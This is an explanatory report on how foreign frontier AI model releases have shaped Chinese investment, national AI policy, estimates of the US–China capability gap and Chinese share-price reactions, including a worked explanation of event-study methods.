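# How Foreign Frontier AI Releases Affect Investment and National Strategy in China

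## Foreign AI models in China and the institutions that respond to them

Over the past decade, American companies and their subsidiaries built most of the AI systems that redefined what the technology could do, and Chinese investors, companies and officials have measured their own country against those systems. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. Two months after the match with Ke, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan with targets to 2030. ChatGPT, a chatbot released by the American company OpenAI in November 2022, set off a rush among Chinese firms to build equivalents. In 2026 the Mythos models from Anthropic, another American company, prompted the same comparison, but by then the best Chinese models trailed by months rather than years.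 Investment and new policy followed each of these events, though how much of either the foreign models caused is harder to establish than the sequence suggests.

### Frontier, open-weight and closed models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in the world at the time of its release. A foreign release occurs when a laboratory outside China publishes or announces such a model.

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone in any country with enough hardware can download and run it. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its owner or a cloud partner. People use it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. API customers pay by the token, a fragment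 of a word. The owner of a closed model can refuse access to a customer or a whole country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, while several Chinese developers publish the weights of theirs. As a result, programmers in the United States can download these Chinese models the day they are released, but programmers in China have to get around access restrictions to use the newest American models.

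These are the foreign releases that matter most for China's response:

| Date | Release | Developer | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, May 2017 | AlphaGo's matches with Lee Sedol and Ke Jie | DeepMind (Google) | Go above the level of the best human players |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | A general-purpose chatbot open to the public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | A large step up in reasoning and exam performance |
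| February 2024 | Sora (announcement) | OpenAI | Realistic video of up to a minute from a written prompt |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview) | OpenAI | Long step-by-step reasoning before an answer |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | A jump in hacking ability; access for selected organisations only |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | A model of the Mythos class for general use, with safeguards |
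| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | New models from the three leading American developers |

Two Chinese releases serve as a comparison. DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), K3 reportedly beat the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on some benchmarks.

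### How foreign models reach China

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits mainland China and Hong Kong, and the company may suspend accounts used from places not on the list. In July 2024 OpenAI also began to block its API there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) went further, extending the company's ban to any firm more than 50% owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the firm operates. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models.

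The Chinese state also restricts access to foreign AI models. Since August 2023 it has required AI services to pass a screening and register before they open to the public. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* describes a 2024 case in which the internet regulator's Chongqing branch summoned a small studio with more than ten websites and ordered it to disable access to ChatGPT. Enforcement has been uneven. Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found in spring 2025 that the government had explicitly banned only ChatGPT, while Claude and Google's Gemini were inaccessible behind the Great Firewall, the state's filter on the foreign internet.

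Neither barrier stops knowledge of a new model from reaching China. News reports, demonstrations and research papers give a competent laboratory enough information to start work. Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Tech Monitor in early 2023 that after Google published BERT, an early language model, the Chinese search company Baidu had its own version, ERNIE, in a little under a year. ChatGPT was based mainly on research that was already a few years old.

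Using the model takes more effort. Individuals connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide their location, and many buy accounts from resellers. Qian found that Claude was the most popular of the American models that sellers could name openly on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and that the busiest seller had more than 50,000 transactions. A month of Claude Pro cost 65 yuan (about $9) through an unofficial mirror site, compared with Anthropic's price of $20. Start-ups and professional users tend to use relay services, known as "transfer stations", which buy API access abroad and resell it in China. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED report from June 2026, called them a cottage industry. In one office building in Beijing's university district, six of roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude, according to an occupant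 cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cited reports that two large companies, ByteDance and the payments company Ant Group, had used Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

Programmers are the most eager customers of relay services, because the American lead has lasted longest in coding. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, warned the public about these services. Most of its notice concerned data leaks, but the ministry also said that some operators quietly substitute a cheaper model for the premium one, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). Some Chinese opinions of Claude may therefore be based on a different model. By August the authorities had begun a sweep of relay services.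 In *清查AI中转站*, a commentary on that sweep, Tian (田) expected small developers to have to choose between Chinese models, lawful access through an entity abroad, and higher compliance costs.

Foreign models also reach China through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also says that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with all three firms and lobbies for tighter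 chip controls, and its evidence comes largely from its own logs, so these figures are an interested party's accusation. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that Chinese regulators pursued a related charge in September 2026, sending officials to question staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about whether the companies had passed users' prompts to Claude.

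People unwilling to go to this trouble can use Chinese substitutes, which have benefited from the absence of the American products. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ said in 2025 that this absence had spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. When OpenAI announced its 2024 API block, Baidu offered former OpenAI customers 50 million free tokens, and Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu made similar offers, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Two years later, the substitutes can handle much ordinary work. In The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, a Chinese entrepreneur in Los Angeles, who could use both Claude and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, said that GLM-5.2 matched Claude on around 70% of daily tasks. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens, against $10 for Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5. A video creator in Chengdu, whose Claude account Anthropic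 had just blocked again, still thought Claude was smarter at complex coding.

### The companies, investors and officials who respond

Four large technology companies can fund their responses to foreign releases from their own revenue. Alibaba runs shopping sites and China's largest cloud business, and develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. Baidu runs the country's best-known search engine and develops the ERNIE models.

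The model companies are younger and depend far more on how good their latest model is. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's true goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which goes by Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM series, and MiniMax builds models for text, video and software agents. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so ordinary investors can buy shares directly in a Chinese model developer.

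Private venture capital firms, large technology companies and the state all finance start-ups like these. Much of the state's money passes through government guidance funds, which are meant to draw private capital into industries that officials favour. State venture funding predates the AI boom. Governments in China created an average of 238 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

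The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data, and it has written most of the country's binding rules on AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. It had little to do with AI policy until ChatGPT appeared, when the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate the other ministries, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. The NDRC can also block deals, and in April 2026 it prohibited the foreign acquisition of the AI start-up Manus, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. The Ministry of Science and Technology was probably the lead author of the 2017 plan. Since a reorganisation in 2023 it has also served as the office of a Communist Party commission, and it now works mainly on scientific strategy and advice to the leadership.

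Real authority lies with Xi Jinping, the Politburo Standing Committee and the Party commissions to which the ministries report. Very little of their deliberation becomes public. For instance, nobody outside has confirmed how the NDRC's coordinating role works, and Sheehan describes parts of this account of the bureaucracy as informed speculation. Outsiders have to infer the leadership's reaction to a foreign release from the documents, appointments and meetings that follow.

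### From a release to a decision

For a foreign release to change investment or policy in China, several things have to happen in order:

1. A laboratory publishes or announces a model, and people in China learn something about what AI can now do, what it costs, or who is able to build it.
2. They compare this with what they had expected. A model that is impressive but expected should change little.
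3. Those who were surprised revise their view of where China stands, or of how much AI is worth.
4. Investors and companies move money, and officials change plans, budgets or rules.

In early 2023, the Chinese technology investor Rui Ma told Tech Monitor that people in the industry had thought they were "way ahead" of Silicon Valley, with more interesting ideas for the mobile internet, until ChatGPT proved them wrong. In Ma's account, they concluded that nobody in China had had the vision to build it, not that the country lacked talent or understanding of the technique. Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT’s rise has China scrambling to catch up*, found that the technology giants, which had invested heavily in AI for a decade, were also surprised.

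Foreign releases can also affect spending at very small companies. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an image-generation company with four employees, had been replacing one banned Claude account after another. In November 2026, Google's new Gemini 4 Neon traced a fault in Liu's service that Claude had failed to find. According to Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Liu added three Gemini accounts and said the money for replacing the next lost Claude account might go to Google instead. No Chinese company gained from this change, which shows that a foreign release can simply move Chinese spending from one foreign supplier to another.

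A surprising release can also move investors in either direction. A much better American model is evidence that AI as a whole is worth more, but also that Chinese developers may win a smaller share of that value. Whether investors buy or sell Chinese AI shares depends on which of these they give more weight.

The slower a response to a model release, the more time other events have to influence it. Share prices can react within hours, but a venture investment takes months to negotiate, a data centre takes longer to build, and a national plan may take a year or more to draft.

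### Chip controls, the economy and China's own models

Three of those other events or developments come up repeatedly, and two of them happened within two months of ChatGPT's release. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November. A week later, after street protests, the Chinese government abandoned most of its zero-COVID policy of lockdowns and mass testing. A comparison of Chinese investment or policy before and after the end of 2022 therefore reflects the combined effects of the chip restrictions, ChatGPT and the end of zero-COVID.

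The chip controls threatened the supply of compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the controls had a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. No one could know this in late 2022, when the controls looked as if they might threaten the survival of Chinese AI. The controls would have given companies and officials a reason to spend on domestic chips even without ChatGPT, though ChatGPT made the chips look more valuable.

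China's weak economy gave the government reason to go easier on technology companies and look for new sources of growth, regardless of what OpenAI did. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023 and property investment dropped by a tenth. Meanwhile, the end of lockdowns was itself good for Chinese shares. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the softer line on AI after 2022 to both technological competition and economic need, and does not estimate how much each contributed.

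The effects of Chinese models are the hardest of the three to separate from those of foreign releases. After DeepSeek R1, leaders invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster. This response came from confidence, whereas the response to ChatGPT had come from alarm. In 2026 Kimi K3 followed Claude Fable 5 by about a month, and an investor who bought Chinese AI shares that August could have been reacting to either. Chinese models also depend partly on foreign ones. ERNIE followed BERT, and if Anthropic's account of distillation is even roughly right, some recent Chinese models learned in part from Claude. Some of the apparent effect of a Chinese release may therefore be the delayed effect of a foreign one, but no one has measured how much.

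## What foreign releases reveal about Chinese AI capability

A foreign AI release lets people in China compare their country's AI directly with the new model. Before the release, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how many papers Chinese researchers publish or how well Chinese companies' products sell. If no Chinese laboratory has anything similar, that evidence was misleading, and the time Chinese laboratories then take to match the foreign model measures how far behind they were.

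### What papers, patents and facial recognition missed

In late 2022, indirect evidence suggested that China was strong in AI. Jiang and Feng, in *ChatGPT sparks investment frenzy and soul searching in China’s artificial intelligence drive*, recall that a Politburo study session judged AI strategically important in 2018, and that the government and private investors then put large sums into start-ups. Companies such as SenseTime and Megvii had made China a leader in facial recognition. The five institutions that published the most AI papers were all Chinese, according to *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, a study by the American think tank ITIF. China had also overtaken the United States in AI patents around 2020. By 2023 it was granting 183,302 a year, compared with 48,197 in the United States, according to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford University summary of research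 by the economist Hanming Fang and colleagues.

None of this measured the ability to build a general language model. A company can excel at recognising faces, a narrow task, without learning how to train a model that writes, translates and programs. Patent totals combine many fields, which obscured China's late start in language processing, the field that mattered most. American patenting in that field grew early and steadily, while Chinese patenting accelerated sharply only after 2020. Chinese inventors also cited American AI patents more intensively than Americans cited Chinese ones. The Chinese patents did have value, since investors priced AI patents above other patents in both countries, but a large number of useful patents is weak evidence of leadership.

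Counts of papers had a similar flaw. ITIF found that China produced 12,450 publications on generative AI in 2023 and the United States 12,030, but China held only one of the top ten places for the most cited research, while the United States held five. China's leading publishers were all academic institutions, whereas the American ones included companies such as OpenAI and Meta, which could turn research into products. A count of finished models would have been a better warning. In 2023 the United States produced 61 notable machine-learning models and China produced 15.

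People still confuse the inputs to AI with AI capability. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes Americans who cite China's engineers, data and electricity as proof that it is catching up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use that power for AI without enough advanced chips.

### The self-criticism of 2023 and the responses to Sora and o1

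Soon after ChatGPT appeared, an anonymous post about why China had not built it went viral. The author compared Chinese technology companies to parents who send a smart child out to make quick money instead of supporting his studies, while the kid next door publishes a revolutionary doctoral paper. The author argued that these companies were too short-sighted to bear the cost of long-term research and rushed towards whatever they could sell soon. Jiang and Feng report that many internet users found the comparison apt.

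The complaint is consistent with Rui Ma's view that Chinese companies had lacked vision, not talent. It also implies that investors could remedy the problem by spending more patiently. Jiang and Feng point to two other obstacles that investors could do little about, a censored internet and a lack of advanced chips. The chip controls may have held back China's attempts to match ChatGPT, but they began less than two months before its release, so they cannot explain why no Chinese company had built something like it first.

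China responded much faster to o1, with DeepSeek publishing R1 only four months after OpenAI's preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, credits DeepSeek with moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that open-weight models had still not matched o1's advance after 11 months on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A laboratory can evidently copy a new type of model quickly and still need a long time to match the original's performance.

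Chinese companies eventually surpassed Sora, OpenAI's video model. By the summer of 2026, ByteDance's Seedance led the world in video generation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*. This lead was partly a result of OpenAI's withdrawal, since it had shelved Sora because of high running costs. ByteDance was also willing to charge as little as 1% of the going rate.

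### The capability gap as a time lag

Most estimates express the capability gap as a time lag:

gap = date a Chinese model first reached a score − date a foreign model first reached that score

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). yaroslavvb's blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs each leading open-weight model with the earliest closed model at the same level on this index. V4 Pro's match is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released on 17 February, so the lag is 66 days, or 2.2 months. V4 Pro was also eight points behind April's leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 60.

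When a better foreign model appears, the gap in points widens the same day, but the lag in months does not change. The best Chinese model still matches the same older foreign model, and nobody can calculate the lag at the new, higher score until a Chinese laboratory reaches it. An estimate in months therefore describes how quickly China caught up with an earlier foreign model, and may be a poor guide to how long the newest one will stay ahead.

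In late 2026, the best Chinese model appeared to be only a few months behind American models, despite a large gap in benchmark scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on 3 December. Both figures can be right if American models improved very quickly during the autumn.

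Part of the gap in points came from a change to the index. Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Scores from different editions of a benchmark are not comparable. On SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark, the same version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 77 in April 2024 and 75 in June, according to ITIF's figures.

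### Why the estimates differ

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier, nearly four times the lag on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It assumes that the probability of a model solving a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro came out at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as good. V4 Pro's closest match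 was GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months older.

The measured gap depends heavily on which tests go into the score. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, but so did several other models, and a test cannot show much of a gap when all the models score near 100%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hacking challenges, they scored 32% and 71%.

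Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions from public benchmarks. DeepSeek's own figures made V4 Pro look about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included two with non-public questions, one of which was PortBench. It found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had placed between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved 75% of a well-known public coding benchmark but scored only 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. This doesn't prove that Zhipu trained on the public test, since PortBench may demand different skills, but it is a good reason to discount developers' own comparisons.

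CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so agreement from an institute elsewhere is useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Both institutes judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI found a longer lag of almost seven months when the model had to attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It treats this as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

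The gap also varies by subject. *Prediction*, an analysis of 18 benchmark measures by the software company Doubleword, found that open-weight models had cut their lag in coding from 15 months to a month or two, while most of their other lags had grown moderately. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Judging Chinese AI by its coding therefore suggests a rapid catch-up that is largely absent in other subjects.

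Many of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same in 2026, when the best open-weight models are Chinese, but this was not always so. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier was Llama 2, which the American company Meta released in 2023.

Comparing models by public release date probably also understates the American lead, because American laboratories often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead to correct for this, though that figure is the author's personal estimate.

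AISI found that Chinese models cost less per task than the Anthropic models it paired them with. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4 Pro cost $0.28 and the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Evaluators usually give each model the same number of tokens. If they gave each one the same amount of money, the Chinese models could make many more attempts, and the gap might be smaller. However, CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability.

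American politicians and officials have generally quoted longer lags than independent researchers have. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that before Kimi K3 appeared in July, policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lag. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as putting the American lead at "only six to nine months" while arguing that the United States had no time to lose.

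The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used this index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* to measure how far open models have lagged closed ones on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for hacking. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, based its estimate on the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

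| Date in 2026 | Source | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| 29 May | Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight with best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with US models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
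| July | Axios | Estimates that US policymakers had relied on | 6 to 12 months |
| 15 September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight with closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| 16 October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, benchmark scores | 93 days |

The gap is shrinking by some measures but not all. AISI put the lag in hacking at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in 2026. By yaroslavvb's measure, the lag fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's average rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A lag of four to seven months fits most of the 2026 evidence, with shorter lags in coding and longer ones on unfamiliar or lengthy tasks.

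### Repeatable progress or fast following

Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, three Chinese companies released language models close to the frontier. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 on 16 June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Alibaba followed about two weeks later with Qwen3.8-Max, which the Los Angeles Times said appeared to match or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told the newspaper that DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 had looked exceptional, but that China now seemed to have "a repeatable system for producing models close to the global frontier".

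The number of companies involved is the best evidence for Zhao's view. CAISI (2025) had already noted "growing depth" in Chinese AI the previous November, when it tested an earlier Kimi model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek succeeded with R1 by adopting a new idea very quickly, whereas Moonshot succeeded with K3 by improving and enlarging every familiar part of the process, from data to algorithms. Other companies can more easily repeat Moonshot's kind of success. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, that the gap in benchmark scores had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and fell to 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but Bloomberg Intelligence gave the same figure for September.

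The competing explanation is that Chinese laboratories are very good at following. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader and faces less wind. They can distill American models and use methods that American laboratories have already proved. According to Interconnects, the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, which followers buy later at a steep discount. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. The larger figure is uncertain because it assumes that the American advantage in computing power would otherwise produce a lead of about 13 months.

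Claude Mythos Preview brought a jump in hacking ability in April 2026, which made it possible to test whether Chinese models could match it. Kimi K3 came out three months later. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers tried it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a month before K3, had completed 11. Chinese models were improving quickly, but they still could not match the new American ability.

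Moonshot's own benchmarks also showed K3 behind Fable 5, the newest American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 of these benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them, but beat Fable 5 on only 12.

The two explanations are compatible. Several Chinese companies can now build models near the frontier, which was not true in early 2023, and they seem able to keep doing so. There is much less evidence that they could do it as quickly without American models to follow. That evidence would be stronger if a Chinese language model introduced a major new ability, as o1 and Mythos Preview did, and American laboratories had to catch up.

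Bloomberg Intelligence expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in 2027 because of new American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months. American laboratories have also made their models harder to copy. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be difficult to tell how much is due to the chip restrictions and how much to the barriers to copying.

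## How Chinese stock markets react to foreign releases

In early 2023, investors bid up shares in Chinese companies they associated with ChatGPT, before any Chinese company had released a rival to it. By 9 February, shares in CloudWalk Technology, a facial-recognition company, had gained around 120% since the start of the year, and shares in Beijing Haitian Ruisheng, which prepares data for training AI models, had gained around 190%, according to Caixin's *Shanghai Bourse Probes AI Firms’ Stock Surge on Chatbot Fervor* (2023). Shares in Hanwang Technology, a maker of recognition software that expected a loss for 2022, rose by the 10% daily limit on six consecutive trading days, according to Feng's *Is ChatGPT chatting up the Chinese stock market?*.

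The Shanghai Stock Exchange asked CloudWalk and Haitian Ruisheng to explain. Both replied that they did not work with OpenAI and earned nothing from ChatGPT. Haitian Ruisheng also warned in its 9 February filing that its shares traded at 330 times earnings, compared with 59 times for its industry (海天瑞声, 2023). CloudWalk had no earnings, but its shares traded at 10.9 times net assets, compared with 4.3 times for its industry, according to the newspaper article *ChatGPT还能炒吗* (2023). The internet company 360 Security Technology, whose shares had also jumped, admitted that its own chatbot technology was only slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier.

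The same day, the state-backed Securities Times warned on its front page about "fake concepts", recalling earlier crazes for virtual reality and anti-virus garments, according to *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (Reuters, 2023). *Chinese AI Firms Cloudwalk, Haitian Plunge* (Liao, 2023) reported that CloudWalk closed down 9.3% and Haitian Ruisheng 2.6%. Shares in Google's parent company had just slumped after its new chatbot made a mistake in a demonstration, which may also have contributed to the falls.

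Haitian Ruisheng's shares beat the market by more than 200 percentage points over the 30 trading days to 8 February, according to its filing, so the general boost to Chinese shares from the end of zero-COVID cannot explain the gain. ChatGPT was released on 30 November, but CloudWalk and Haitian Ruisheng made most of their gains in the eight trading days after the Lunar New Year holiday in late January. Investors seem to have reacted more to the growing excitement about ChatGPT than to its release.

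### Why a product unavailable in China moves Chinese shares

ChatGPT was not available in China, which left its potential customers there to Chinese companies. Baidu's shares rose more than 15% on 7 February 2023, when it said it would launch its own chatbot in March. Investors were betting on a substitute, which was reasonable because Baidu already had its ERNIE models.

Investors may also expect state support. If an American company proves that a technology matters, Chinese officials may fund domestic versions of it or tell public bodies to buy them. A share price cannot show how much of a gain comes from this expectation, because the same investors usually also expect higher private demand.

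Neither reason explains the share price of Haitian Ruisheng, which got only about 10% of its business from language processing. Speculators can buy a company's shares without expecting it to profit from ChatGPT, as long as they expect to sell them for more the next week. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Fervor Is So Hot That Chinese Firms Call for Caution* (2023) noted that traders in China had previously chased shares linked to blockchain and to meat substitutes, even though the country barely had a market for meat substitutes at the time. Share prices can move by only 10% a day for most A-shares and 20% on the two boards for younger technology companies. These limits spread a surge over several days, because buyers who cannot get shares at the limit have to try again the next morning.

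A foreign release should hurt a Chinese company that sells a competing model. The ban on American services protects such a company only in China, and MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions to Mythos Preview, includes the argument that the model undermines Chinese laboratories' business models. However, share prices could hardly reflect such damage before January 2026, when Zhipu and MiniMax became the first listed Chinese companies whose main business was their own general-purpose models. The 2023 rally is therefore weak evidence of how investors judged China's chances against OpenAI.

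### How an event study works

An event study tries to separate the effect of an event on a share price from the ordinary movement of the market. It has five steps:

1. Choose the event and the first day on which investors could trade on it, called day 0.
2. Take a period before the event, often 100 to 200 trading days, and measure how the share normally moves with the market. This gives two numbers. α is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and β is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%.
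3. For each day around the event, calculate the abnormal return, the part that the market does not explain:

   abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

4. Add up the abnormal returns over the chosen days, known as the event window. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.
5. Compare this sum with the share's usual variation, or average it over many companies, to judge whether chance could have produced it.

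Suppose a Chinese AI company has an α of 0.1% and a β of 1.2, and a foreign lab releases a model on day 0. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% | +1.3% | +6.0% | +4.7% |
| 1 | −0.5% | −0.5% | +3.0% | +3.5% |
| 2 | +2.0% | +2.5% | +1.0% | −1.5% |

The actual returns add up to 10%, but the cumulative abnormal return is only 6.7% because the market was rising too. Even that 6.7% could be chance. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3% a day, the standard deviation over three days is 3% × √3, or about 5.2%. The 6.7% gain is only 1.3 times that, and researchers usually want a ratio of about two.

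Averaging share-price reactions across 100 companies gives a much more precise estimate if each company's event falls on a different date, because their random movements mostly cancel out. But a foreign release falls on the same date for every company, and AI shares tend to rise and fall together. The average therefore includes the effect of anything else that moved them that week, and adding more companies will not remove it.

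### What event studies have found

王 and 杨 (2024), in *ChatGPT全球发布事件对中国基金市场的绩效研究*, applied the method to 432 Chinese investment funds around the release of ChatGPT. Funds linked to ChatGPT had positive abnormal returns in the following two weeks. They argue that because ChatGPT had not entered China, its success raised hopes for Chinese companies that might build something similar. But China abandoned zero-COVID one week after the release. The method removes the effect of reopening on the average share or fund, but not any extra benefit to technology companies.

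Chou, Chen and He (2026), in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, studied several announcements, which makes them less likely to mistake other news from the same week for OpenAI's effect. They compared Taiwanese AI concept stocks with similar companies that investors did not associate with AI. The AI stocks did better after the announcements, and their advantage grew over longer windows. Investors' reactions depended partly on whether brokers and financial websites recognized a company as an AI stock, whereas its research spending had little long-term effect. This fits the Chinese experience of 2023, when being labelled an AI stock seemed to matter more than what a company did. Taiwan is an imperfect guide to the mainland, though, because its companies make much of the hardware that American laboratories use, so they profit directly when those laboratories grow.

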